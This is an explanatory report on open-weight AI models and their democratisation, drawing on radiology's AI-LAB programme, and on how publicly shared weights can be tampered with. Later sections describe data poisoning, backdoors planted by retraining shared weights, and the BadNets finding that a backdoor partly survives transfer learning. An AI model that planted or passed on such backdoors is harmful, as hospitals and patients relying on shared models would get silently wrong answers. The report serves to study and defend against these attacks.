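# Democratising AI and the risk of tampering with publicly shared model weights

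## Model weights, model hubs and what integrity means

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples rather than on rules written by a programmer. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. Many developers publish their weights as files that anyone may download, run, alter and republish. Supporters call this the democratisation of AI, a phrase with several meanings, all of which involve widening participation in AI. It also means that a hospital or company may run a model that strangers have had the chance to alter. Tampering means altering a model or its files so that the model no longer is, or does, what its recipient believes.

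### Weights, and why developers share them as files

In a neural network, the kind of model this report covers, each weight is a number that sets how strongly one value in a long calculation affects another. A chest X-ray, for example, enters as a grid of brightness values. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, passes them through further layers of the same kind, and then produces a probability for each possible finding. Training starts with weights that give useless answers. The training program compares each answer with the correct one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights and a description of how to arrange them has the model. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so nobody can tell by looking at the file whether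 someone has changed it.

Producing the numbers is expensive and copying them is cheap. Arcee AI, an American start-up, released a language model in 2026 called Trinity-Large-Thinking, with about 400 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, the company trained the base model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for 33 days, at a cost of roughly $20 million. That comes to about 1.6 million GPU-hours. The size of the resulting file follows from the number of parameters and the space that each one takes up. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision for published weights:

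400 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 800 billion bytes, or 800 gigabytes

A one-gigabit-per-second connection transfers that much data in a little under two hours. Running the model also requires a computer with enough memory to hold the whole file, but the recipient still avoids a month of training on two thousand chips.

The gap depends on the size of the model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the training of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model of 671 billion parameters, at 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.576 million, and that of the much smaller Olmo 3.1 at about $2.75 million. Both sums work out at two dollars per GPU-hour, so they appear to cover only the recorded computing time, without salaries or failed runs. Newer projects can cost far more. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, another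 American start-up, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or some seven million GPU-hours, on a single late stage of training its model Beam. By contrast, the title of *Puro-2B* (2026) puts the cost of training a model of about two billion parameters at no more than $5,090. A modest laboratory could retrain a model of that size, but almost nobody could retrain one like Trinity. This matters for security as well as for budgets, because someone who cannot afford the training run cannot repeat it to check whether the published file is what such a run would produce.

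### What a model hub holds

A model hub is a website where people upload and download models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined five of them: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Hugging Face is the best known, and the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it is buying the company. Siddiq and colleagues counted around 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in January, and Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put the number at more than 3 million in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

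Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) found that about half the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. An altered file could therefore reach almost nobody or a great many people, depending on which model it belonged to.

Each model on a hub has a repository, a folder of files under the name of the account that uploaded it. The weights file takes up nearly all the space. A configuration file records the number, size and arrangement of the layers. Hugging Face's *Uploading models* describes these two files as the basic contents and recommends adding a model card, a page of text on what the model is for and where it came from. The uploader writes the card, so a reader at first has only the uploader's word that it is accurate.

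A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The example repository in Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* holds both tokenizer and model files. An imaging model needs similar preparation steps, which resize each scan and put its brightness values on the scale used in training. Some repositories also contain program code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a configuration file could fully describe the standard layers of early networks, but newer designs often have parts it can't describe, so the author has to share the Python code along with the weights. They analysed around 45,000 repositories with such custom code.

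Integrity is a property of the whole repository, because files other than the weights also affect what the model does. If someone changed only the brightness scaling in an imaging model's repository, the weights would be identical to the originals, but the model's answers could still be wrong. The repository's contents can also change over time. The Hugging Face documentation for its transformers library shows that users fetch the tokenizer and the model by name and can specify a fixed version. If they don't, the library takes the current default version, so two hospitals that used the same name a month apart may have different models.

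### Open-weight, open-source and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and code that produced them are also public. "Open-source" implies a fuller release, though people use the term loosely. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reserves it for models that come with training code and other data as well as weights. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, apply it to models such as Meta's LLaMA, and note that developers do not always disclose exactly which data they used. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes open-weight AI from open-source AI and cautions that publicly available AI is not necessarily open in a meaningful sense. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, offers a fuller release by publishing training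 data along with its weights. This matters for tampering because outsiders can search published training data for planted examples, but from the weights alone they have to infer what the data contained.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. The user sends it a question or an image through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and gets back an answer. Most well-known hosted models are closed-weight, meaning that the developer has never released the weights file, but companies host open-weight models too, so the same weights may be available both through an API and as a download. Customers of a hosted service never hold the file, so they cannot alter or inspect it and rely on the provider to run the model it advertises.

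Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia on the security responsibilities that pass to whoever downloads a model's weights. Closed-weight models often come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files, so the recipient has to supply those protections. Microsoft and Nvidia also warn that someone may have modified, repackaged or redistributed an open-weight model before an organisation gets it.

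### Pre-training, fine-tuning and derived models

Developers build large models in stages. The first stage, pre-training, usually takes most of the computing. In it, the model learns from a very large, general body of data. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task. For example, a radiology group might take a network that someone else pre-trained on general images and fine-tune it on several thousand of its own labelled scans.

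The later stages of developing a model can take much less compute than the earlier ones. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours for each step in one model's development: about 25,100 for the broad phase of continued pre-training (further training on general text), about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning, 763 for the final reinforcement learning run, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving grades, and 8 for compression into a smaller format. The list leaves out tests and discarded runs. Supervised fine-tuning took substantial compute in this project, but anyone who starts from the finished weights can make a changed version with a very small fraction of the compute used for the original.

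A derived model is one made from another model. Some are fine-tuned copies, and others are adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user loads on top of an unchanged base model. Quantised models store each number in fewer bits, so Trinity's 800 gigabytes would shrink to about 200 at half a byte per parameter. Merged models combine the weights of two or more others, for instance by averaging them. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset hosted on Hugging Face, attributes 134,553 derived models to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Of these, 94,320 are adapters, 28,908 are fine-tuned models and 9,564 are quantised. The dataset records no merged models for any organisation, which suggests that its sorting method misses them.

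Other counts differ widely. Hugging Face's spring report listed more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Rai (2026) reported more than 300,000 in August. The dates explain some of the spread, and the rest probably comes from different definitions of a derivative.

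Derivatives can also be built on other derivatives. The third-largest source of derivatives in the report that Constellation Research quotes is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantised and ready-to-tune form. Many of its builds extend the Qwen family. A person who downloads a derivative of an Unsloth build of Qwen is two steps away from Alibaba, and has to trust whoever carried out each step. Nearly all of these changes are made honestly, and allowing them is the main purpose of open weights, but they make it harder to say what it would mean for a shared model to be intact.

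### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually group their aims into three categories. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) defines them for medical data.

Confidentiality means that nobody discloses data to unauthorised people. In radiology, software that strips names and birth dates from a scan can leave other descriptive data in the file that identify the patient, and a head scan may hold enough detail to reconstruct the face. Integrity means that no unauthorised person has altered the data, by accident or on purpose. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration in which researchers used a neural network to add signs of disease to three-dimensional scans or remove them. Availability means that authorised people can access and use the data. The Conti and WannaCry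 ransomware attacks on the Irish and British health services show the danger, because radiologists cannot report on scans they cannot open.

A developer who publishes a model chooses to give up the confidentiality of its weights, but publication can also expose people in the training data, who made no such choice. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe how an attacker with full access to a hospital's cancer model might work out whether a certain person's record was in its training set. If it was, the attacker would learn that the person had been a patient there and had, or once had, cancer. Publication tends to improve availability, because a downloaded copy keeps working even if the hub or the developer stops operating.

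Integrity is hard to define for open-weight models. It is usually defined as the absence of unauthorised alteration, but the licence of an open-weight model commonly authorises everyone to alter their own copy. A hospital that fine-tunes a chest X-ray model and publishes the result under its own name, with a fair description, has changed nearly every weight but deceived nobody. Someone who uploads the same altered file as the developer's original has breached its integrity, because the file is not what the recipient has reason to think it is. A breach can also happen without malice, through a corrupted download or an unannounced update. An update matters because a model that learns from new data may lose abilities it had before, an effect that Kelly and colleagues discuss as catastrophic forgetting. An intact model may still be a poor one, since the file that the developer released may itself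 read scans badly.

### Altering the model, its training data or its input

Suppose a hospital uses a downloaded model to look for nodules in lung CT scans, and the model misses one because of an attack. The attacker could have interfered at any of several points, and the location of the evidence would depend on which one.

An attacker may have interfered before the model existed, by changing the labels on training images or adding images of their own so that the model learned something false. This is called data poisoning. Kelly and colleagues point out that the damage may become apparent only when someone evaluates the finished model. Large datasets contain millions or billions of items, too many for people to look through. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that, for numerous applications, an attacker needs to manipulate less than 10% of the data to teach a model a hidden function, such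 as a backdoor, which stays dormant until a chosen signal appears in the input. The developer then publishes the poisoned model in good faith. Comparing the hospital's copy with the developer's doesn't reveal the poisoning, because the two files are identical.

Tampering with the model itself happens after training, when somebody changes the finished weights or another file in the repository and passes the altered version on. This person needs no access to the hospital or the original training data. The developer's own copy remains intact, so comparing the two versions would expose the change, if the hospital can get a trustworthy original.

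An attacker may also leave the model intact and alter the scan. Someone inside the hospital's network could erase the nodule from the image, as in the 2019 demonstration, and a radiologist would miss it too. Kelly and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no real attack of this kind. A subtler method leaves the nodule in place and adds faint noise, computed to push the model towards the wrong answer. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, may look unchanged to a human reader. Publishing weights helps this attacker even if nobody tampers with the file, because, as Hintersdorf and colleagues explain, the attacker can work out the noise on a private copy of the model and then use it against the one in service.

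Data poisoning and model tampering can overlap. An attacker can download a sound model, fine-tune it on a few doctored examples and upload the result. For the recipient, this still counts as tampering with the model, because the file on the hospital's computer differs from an untouched original that exists somewhere.

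## What democratising AI means, and the case for it in radiology

Most people who download a sound model, change it and upload the result are the participants whom supporters of open weights want to help, though some may be attackers. How much openness these participants need depends on what they hope to do, and "democratising AI" covers several different aims. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, has argued for democratisation and built software for it. Its work can be used to assess how much model sharing the case for taking part in AI requires.

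### Four meanings of democratisation

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies use the phrase to mean four things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and a wider say in its governance.

Democratising use means making AI tools cheap and easy enough for many people to use. A website that reads X-rays uploaded by village doctors would do this, even if the provider never shared the model's weights. Seger and colleagues mention that such tools could bring medical advice to people who cannot afford it or live too far away.

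Democratising development means helping more people to design, train and adapt AI systems. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, let anyone download and modify that model. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, argued that nobody besides the Vietnamese knows what is best for people in Vietnam. Supporters also expect that more contributors will speed up progress and that more outside examiners will find more flaws. Besides publishing models, Seger and colleagues list other ways to involve people, including access to computing power, coordination of joint projects, education, and tools that let people build models without writing code. One joint project, BLOOM, brought together more than 1,000 volunteers over a year to develop a language model that works in 46 languages.

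Democratising profits means spreading the money AI earns, for example through taxes or the proposed Windfall Clause. A company that signed the clause would have to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. It could do so without sharing its model weights with anyone.

Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects more influence over how others use, build and share it. Legislatures can do this, and so can assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts before they decide. The aim is a decision that people accept as fairly made, even if they would have preferred a different one.

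These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new toxins. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from running it themselves. If the public chose, through a fair process, to restrict the tool to licensed laboratories, democratic governance would make its use and development less democratic. The medicines they discovered could still reach everyone.

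A hospital could face a similar choice if it trained a cancer model on its patients' scans and wanted to publish the weights so that smaller hospitals could adapt them. A panel of patients might object because an attacker could work out from the weights whose records were in the training set, the risk that Hintersdorf and colleagues described. Publishing the weights would let more hospitals take part in development, but it would override the people whose data trained the model.

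Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access to AI is not good in itself, and that its value depends on the interests and values of the people it affects. They therefore give priority to democratic decisions, even those that would limit access. They suggest a term like "broad accessibility" for cases where people only mean making AI available to everyone.

Their ranking is easier to accept than to apply. They acknowledge that existing democratic institutions can decide only for their own territory, and that people who volunteer for a consultation may not represent anyone else. A weights file, however, can be copied across any border. Seger and colleagues also observe that Mostaque defended open release as a way to spread control over AI but did not say who should make such a high-stakes decision. A company that publishes its weights gives up control over later uses, but it has usually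 decided to publish on its own, and it cannot recall the copies.

### The argument for radiologists' participation

Allen, Agarwal, Kalpathy-Cramer and Dreyer made the radiological case in *Democratizing AI*, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in July 2019. Allen was chief medical officer of the college's Data Science Institute and Dreyer its chief science officer. The institute had announced its own software, AI-LAB, three months earlier, and Kalpathy-Cramer contributed to the software's design. The article therefore supported a programme that was already under way. Its argument has four steps:

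1. Radiologists already run complex software in their work.
2. Most of them nevertheless feel shut out of AI.
3. If they understand AI, validate it and help to build it, it is more likely to be safe and to suit their patients.
4. The profession should therefore have the means to do all three.

The article's abstract is about professional participation and contains nothing about publishing weights or tampering. Its argument therefore concerns mainly the democratisation of development and, to a lesser extent, use. The argument gives radiologists a say in how AI develops, but democratic governance in Seger and colleagues' sense would also have to include patients.

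The first step is true, since radiologists read scans on networked systems that store and display them. Using these systems shows they can learn to operate new software, but judging whether a statistical model is reliable is a different skill, and they may need training for it.

Some evidence supports the second step, though it is more about involvement than feelings. In *ACR engages in collaborations for AI development with launch of AI-LAB platform*, Allen told HCB News that research at institutions with extensive data science resources was driving AI in radiology, and that most radiologists lacked the training to take part. In *ACR's Connect and AI-LAB technical framework*, Brink, Coombs and colleagues (2022) cite a 2020 survey by the college in which about 30% of responding radiologists used AI in their practice. Most of those users worked at larger institutions where they could collaborate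 with scientists.

A 2019 survey of European radiologists, *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, gave a similar picture. Of the 675 who answered, 57.8% had no involvement in research projects to develop AI, while 11.0% were helping to develop systems and 9.0% were testing them. Some of those not involved may have had other interests. Asked what radiologists should do in AI development, 64.3% chose supervising every stage and only 27.9% chose developing applications. By the 2024 survey, *Impact of AI on radiology*, the proportion using AI in practice had risen from 20.4% to 47.9%, but the proportion who chose developing applications had fallen to 23.3%. People who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so interest in building models may be lower still across the profession. The surveys support Allen and his co-authors more strongly on radiologists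 overseeing AI development than on radiologists building AI themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the best evidence for that step comes from models that perform worse outside the hospital where they were developed. In a blog post quoted in *#ACR2019*, an April 2019 article on HealthManagement.org, Allen wrote that many algorithms had "proven brittle" when hospitals tried them outside the institution that had developed them. A network trained on only one hospital's scans may learn features of that hospital's machines or patients along with the signs of disease. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, cite a review in which nearly half of the externally tested deep-learning models performed at least modestly worse in those tests. (Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks.)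 A hospital therefore has good reason to test a model on its own patients before relying on it.

Allen's blog post also explains why developers had not solved the problem by collecting more varied scans. Hospitals were reluctant to release patient data because of privacy concerns, which left developers with narrow training sets and made it hard for institutions to work together. The college's answer was to send the models to the hospitals so that the data could stay there.

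### What AI-LAB and ACR Connect do

The American College of Radiology (2019) announced AI-LAB in April of that year as a free platform on which radiologists would develop AI at their own hospitals, using their own data behind their own firewalls. It said the platform "democratizes" AI by letting radiology departments take part throughout development. Planned activities included sharing algorithms, learning about AI, contributing data, and evaluating and combining models.

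Institutions shared models from the beginning. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Powers New Lab for AI Radiology* (2019) describes how Ohio State University imported a model for heart CT scans that another centre, CCDS, had trained. Ohio State adapted the model to its own data behind its firewall, and the shared approach cut the time for training, validation and testing by days. In June the college announced a larger pilot in which seven institutions would each evaluate a model developed at one institution and optimise it for their own research (*ACR AI-LAB™ Expands Pilot Enabling More Radiologists to Create AI Without Coding*, 2019).

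Brink and colleagues describe the system as it stood in 2022. ACR Connect is software that a hospital installs on its own server or a cloud server it controls. It fetches scans from the hospital's imaging archive and can remove details that identify patients. AI-LAB runs on top of it and lets people without programming skills train and test models.

To test a pneumonia model, a radiologist first picks a "use case", a document written by radiologists and allied professionals that specifies the model's inputs and outputs so that several models can be tested the same way. The radiologist then labels a set of local chest X-rays, downloads a model and runs it on them, and AI-LAB compares its answers with the labels. The model gives each X-ray a probability of pneumonia, and the radiologist chooses the threshold above which the result counts as positive. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches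 more true cases but also produces more false alarms, and the software shows this trade-off as the radiologist adjusts the threshold.

A new user could miss that AI-LAB calculates accuracy only from the scans on which the model produced a usable answer, and counts the others separately. If a model gave no usable answer for the hardest tenth of a hospital's scans, its accuracy on the rest could look better than its performance in the clinic would be. The user therefore has to read the accuracy score together with the number of unanswered scans.

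A hospital can also train a new version of a downloaded model on its own labelled scans. Brink and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies breast density. Its accuracy approached 100% on the training scans but stayed around 60% on scans held back from training, and they conclude that the model had most likely memorised its training data. AI-LAB plots the curves that reveal this, but the user has to interpret them. No-code software lets more people build models, and some of those people will build bad ones. This weakens the claim that participation makes AI safer, at least when people participate by building models rather than testing them.

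Federated learning, another AI-LAB function, trains one model across several hospitals without moving any scans. The college's server sends each hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own data and returns the new version, and the server combines the versions and sends the result out for another round. A common way to combine them is to average each weight, giving more influence to hospitals with more data. For three hospitals with n₁, n₂ and n₃ scans, the new value of a weight is:

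w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

If hospitals with 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 scans return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for the same weight, the server sets it to (200 + 400 + 1,800) / 4,000, or 0.6. Brink and colleagues cite a trial in which a breast-density model trained this way did better on each hospital's test scans than the models the hospitals trained alone. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes federated learning as a way for academic medical centres to train models together without transferring data.

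Most of these activities involve moving a model into or out of a hospital, but they differ in who receives the weights. The table follows Brink and colleagues' account.

| Activity in AI-LAB | What moves | Who receives the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on AI | Videos | Nobody |
| Testing a model on local scans | The model comes in, and the hospital may send its results out | The hospital that runs the test |
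| Adapting a model to local scans | The starting model comes in | The hospital, which can keep the new version to itself |
| Sharing a locally trained model | The new model goes out | Other members of the AI-LAB community |
| Federated learning | Weights travel between the hospitals and the college's server | The participating hospitals and the college |

Some of the models that users download into AI-LAB are already public, but the system does not require hospitals to publish the models they make. The college also controls which new models it distributes. Developers must first submit two files for security checks: the instructions for packaging the model with the software it needs, and a description of the uses the model supports. Such files normally contain no weights, so examining them can reveal a lot about the surrounding software but little about what the network has learned.

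AI-LAB has reached far fewer hospitals than its founders hoped. In December 2020 the college reported, in a magazine article also called *Democratizing AI*, that it had installed AI-LAB at seven institutions and planned to add more than 20 in the next phase. Brink and colleagues counted 13 American hospitals with ACR Connect and AI-LAB in 2022. The college's undated page on *ACR Connect* still lists AI-LAB among its applications. A related programme, ASSESS-AI, monitors how AI products perform after hospitals start to use them. The college was already planning it in 2019, and *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as newly launched.

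### How often radiology researchers share their models

Most radiology models first appear in journal articles, and readers who want to test one need the article to come with a working model. Lee and colleagues examined 268 studies that developed AI models and appeared in five leading radiology journals in 2022. They found that 107 of the studies (39.9%) made their model available, meaning that an outsider could run it on new data.

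The average conceals a large difference between kinds of model. Of the 107 available models, 88 were traditional regression models, out of 120 in the sample. A regression model may have only a handful of weights, and its authors can print all of them in the article. A model that predicts the chance p that a nodule is malignant from its diameter and the patient's age might look like this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × diameter + c × age))

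Anyone who knows a, b and c can put the formula into a spreadsheet. A deep-learning model can have millions of weights, so its authors have to supply them in a file, usually with the code to run the model. Only 13 of the 113 deep-learning studies (11.5%) did this. Lee and colleagues did not count another study that offered its networks on request under an agreement restricting their use.

The deep-learning figure may still overstate what outsiders can use, because Lee and colleagues did not check whether the shared code ran without errors or reproduced the published results. But their sample left out engineering journals and *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors may share more. A count of papers from 2022 also does not show current practice, though *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on eye medicine,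 still describes code and model sharing in radiology as suboptimal.

To test a published model, an outside team needs to run the model itself on scans from the team's own patients and compare the answers with diagnoses the team trusts. Its training code is a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues explain that nobody can recreate a model from its training code without the original data and settings, and that similar data would not guarantee similar performance. If a retrained copy did badly, the team could not tell whether the original claim had been too optimistic or the copy had turned out differently.

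*Radiology* was the only one of the five journals that required authors to disclose their code, and 14 of its 21 deep-learning studies did so. It did not require them to release model weights, and only two of the 21 made their models available. Requiring authors to disclose code evidently does not lead them to release weights as well.

Lee and colleagues note that authors may withhold weights because of commercial interests, medical device rules, data protection and the theoretical possibility that someone could use a model to re-identify patients. They warn that a strict sharing rule might lead some developers to skip peer-reviewed journals and post their papers on preprint sites. As a compromise, they suggest online demonstrations, where a reader submits an image and sees the model's output. These allow some checking, but a hospital generally has to send its scans to someone else's server,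 and the owner can change or withdraw the model at any time.

### How far the argument supports public weights

Allen and his co-authors wanted radiologists to understand, validate and help build AI. These goals require different levels of access to a model. Lessons and demonstrations can teach people how AI works without giving them any weights.

Validation requires the model and the hospital's scans to be on the same computer or within the same secure system. Either public weights or a private arrangement can make this possible. In 2020 the college was already working with developers to let hospitals use AI-LAB to test algorithms on their own data before buying them. A vendor can take part in such a trial without publishing anything. The strong evidence that models do worse outside the hospitals where they were developed therefore supports local testing, but it does not show that weights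 should be public.

The aim of letting more institutions build AI gives more support to sharing weights. Fine-tuning needs a model to start from, and few hospitals can train a good one alone. Allen's blog post listed freely available "base" algorithms among the resources institutions would need to improve existing models or develop their own. This supports sharing weights, though a professional body could supply them to its members without putting them on an open hub. The obstacles Allen stressed were a lack of varied data and a lack of radiologists trained to take part. Shared code was not the main shortage even then. Langlotz, Allen and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Roadmap for Foundational Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* that imaging laboratories were rapidly creating AI systems with open-source methods and tools.

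Publishing the weights lets people test a model without permission from its developer or the college, which a members' scheme cannot do as well. A developer who controls access can choose the testers, limit what they do and withdraw the model if the results are embarrassing. A network of 13 American hospitals also cannot represent patients in Lagos or Hanoi. *Considering the missing science* cites RETFound, a general model for eye medicine whose developers released its architecture and trained weights, as a demonstration of the value of open release. Other researchers can fine-tune it for different diseases. This case for public weights rests on independent replication and reuse. Lee and colleagues make the replication argument directly, while the 2019 argument implies it at most.

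However, sharing model weights can compromise privacy, because a trained model can reveal whose records it learned from. A hospital that refuses to release data on privacy grounds should at least consider whether releasing its model's weights poses a similar risk.

Anyone who uses publicly shared weights also has to monitor how well the model performs, a service that commercial suppliers mostly include in the purchase. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives two examples from the hospital system NYU Langone Health. In one, an upgrade to the electronic health records changed the data a model received, and staff were able to correct the problem because a monitoring system flagged it. The other model predicted which patients would die within two months. When researchers tested it on new patients, its weights had not changed, but some people with lung cancer were living longer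 than it predicted because regulators had approved the drug Keytruda after the model was trained.

Cases like these best support the argument by Allen and his co-authors, because someone at the hospital has to notice when a model no longer suits the hospital's patients. That person needs tools, training, time and permission to run the model. Either a licence or a public download can provide that permission. The case for public weights is strongest for outside researchers checking a published result, because they need the exact file used in the study. But once that file is on an open hub, anyone can republish an altered copy.

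## Why public exchange makes a model easier to tamper with

Anyone who downloads a model from an open hub can alter it. The security argument against public exchange is that an attacker can do this cheaply and republish the model under a name that people trust. Recipients cannot tell from the weights that someone has changed them. If they build a new model on the altered one, the tampering may affect the new model's users as well. Security researchers described this danger two years before Allen and his co-authors published their 2019 article. The evidence is strong for some parts of the argument and thin for others.

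### Obtaining and altering the weights

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examined how someone could attack a neural network at each stage of its development and use in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. They explained that an attacker could change a model's weights directly, or insert a backdoor by retraining the finished model on prepared data. Retraining would not require the original training data. But they assumed the attacker would need full access to the developer's systems, so the developer could defend itself by protecting its files, keeping logs and checking that its staff were reliable.

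Their assumption fits a model that stays with its developer. Publishing the weights removes most of the difficulty of altering a model, because an attacker can retrain a copy on a private computer, where the developer's logs and staff checks have no effect. However, publication does little to help the attacker distribute the altered copy. The attacker has to persuade people to load it, whereas someone who alters a model inside the developer's systems can leave the developer to deliver it.

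Altering a model can take little time and computing power. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) noted in *BadNets* that adapting a pre-trained image network to a new task often took only a few hours on a single GPU. An attacker uses the same methods to retrain a network for a malicious purpose. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on image generators, in which small changes to a model were enough to plant a backdoor activated by a single character or word in the user's request. The attacker needs some skill, because recipients may reject a copy that performs noticeably worse than the original.

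Someone who alters their own copy of an open-weight model usually does nothing unauthorised until they mislead someone about the result. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) classified attacks partly by whether the attacker violates the usual technical limits on access. They counted attacks on shared models as violations because they had in mind a different case, in which someone inserts malicious code into another person's repository. They also asked, without answering, whether a repository that fails to check for manipulation breaches a duty of care, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses a tampered model is liable to customers.

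### Persuading people to load the copy

In 2017 the most popular source of pre-trained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that linked to 39 models for the Caffe software, mostly for recognising images. Gu and colleagues looked for ways an attacker could substitute a file. The easiest was to edit the wiki, either by adding a model or by redirecting an existing link. The attacker could also break into the outside server that stored the weights, or replace the file during a download over an unencrypted connection.

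Many entries included a digest, a short value computed from the file, so that users could check their download. The check would catch a file that someone had replaced on the server, but an attacker who changed the wiki entry could supply a digest that matched the altered file. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no digest. In another entry, for a model called Network in Network, the digest did not match the file. Users had given that entry 49 stars and written 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

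Gu and colleagues checked the entry's revision history and thought this mismatch probably arose because the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the digest. Later accounts have overstated the evidence. Siva Kumar and colleagues, for example, wrote that the mismatch indicated tampering. Gu and colleagues found no tampered model, but they did show that a public warning sign could go without comment, which suggests that real tampering might also escape notice. Caffe's download script checked digests automatically, so the danger was greater for people who downloaded files by hand.

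On a modern hub, where each repository belongs to an account, a stranger can open an account with a name similar to a developer's, but cannot redirect the developer's link as they could by editing a shared wiki. Toolradar, a website that collects technology news, lists reports from May 2026 about a repository on Hugging Face that posed as an OpenAI release. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before Hugging Face removed it, though whoever ran it may have inflated the count. The case is good evidence that a false name can attract attention quickly, but the repository delivered password-stealing software to Windows computers rather than altered weights.

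### Changes that the recipient cannot read

A skilled programmer can read an ordinary program's code and work out what it does. Berghoff and colleagues argue that nobody can do this with the parameters of a deep neural network, so people can essentially detect an attack only when the network behaves incorrectly. Even then, they may not notice the errors or may attribute them to the model's ordinary limits.

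Testing can reveal incorrect behaviour only on the inputs that the tester tries. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate the number of possible inputs with VGG-16, an image network of about 135 million parameters. It accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value:

224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits

The network can therefore receive 2^1,204,224 different images. Nearly all of them would look like random noise, so a hospital can reasonably limit its tests to images that resemble its patients' scans. But an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in such images. The altered model would then score as well as an unaltered one, so the hospital would have no reason to reject it.

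For this reason, Berghoff and colleagues treat models from outside sources as a risk from the planning stage onwards. They write that the safest course is to avoid other parties' data and models. If that is not feasible, they recommend thorough documentation and cryptographic protection along the whole supply chain. Few hospitals can avoid outside data and models, because few can train a good model alone. Documentation and cryptographic protection safeguard a file only once someone applies them, and cannot make up for a fault the file already had.

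The German office later extended its work to language models in *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), which advises companies and public authorities to analyse their own risks before they adopt such a model, and warns that some risk may remain even if they apply every countermeasure. The January 2025 edition covers poisoning attacks, privacy attacks and attacks through manipulated inputs. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a model or sets it up for a particular use. A hospital that adapts a downloaded language model would therefore be both a developer and a user, and would have to deal with the risks of both roles.

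Hintersdorf and colleagues add that even inspecting the training data, which many developers do not publish, could not guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Inspecting the data also would not show whether a third party had changed the weights after publication.

### Faults that pass to derived models

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive when an unsuspecting user adapted a model. They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and gave it a backdoor triggered by a small image on the sign. Then they retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, keeping the early layers, which detect general visual features, and training the last three layers from scratch. For comparison, they made a second Swedish network from an American one without a backdoor.

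On ordinary Swedish signs, the network retrained from a tampered American network was right 74.9% of the time and the untampered one 72.7%, so a user who compared the two would have preferred the tampered one. When the trigger was present, the tampered network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the untampered network still scored 70.2%. A trigger of this kind had reduced the American network's accuracy to 1.3%, so retraining removed much of the effect but not all of it. Gu and colleagues strengthened the inherited backdoor by adjusting the American network before retraining. One adjustment lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

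The experiment shows that a fault can pass from one model to another, but it used a small image network and retrained only some of the layers. Other networks or retraining methods might preserve more or less of a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also pointed out that scripts could convert Caffe models for several other software frameworks, so a tampered model could spread beyond Caffe users.

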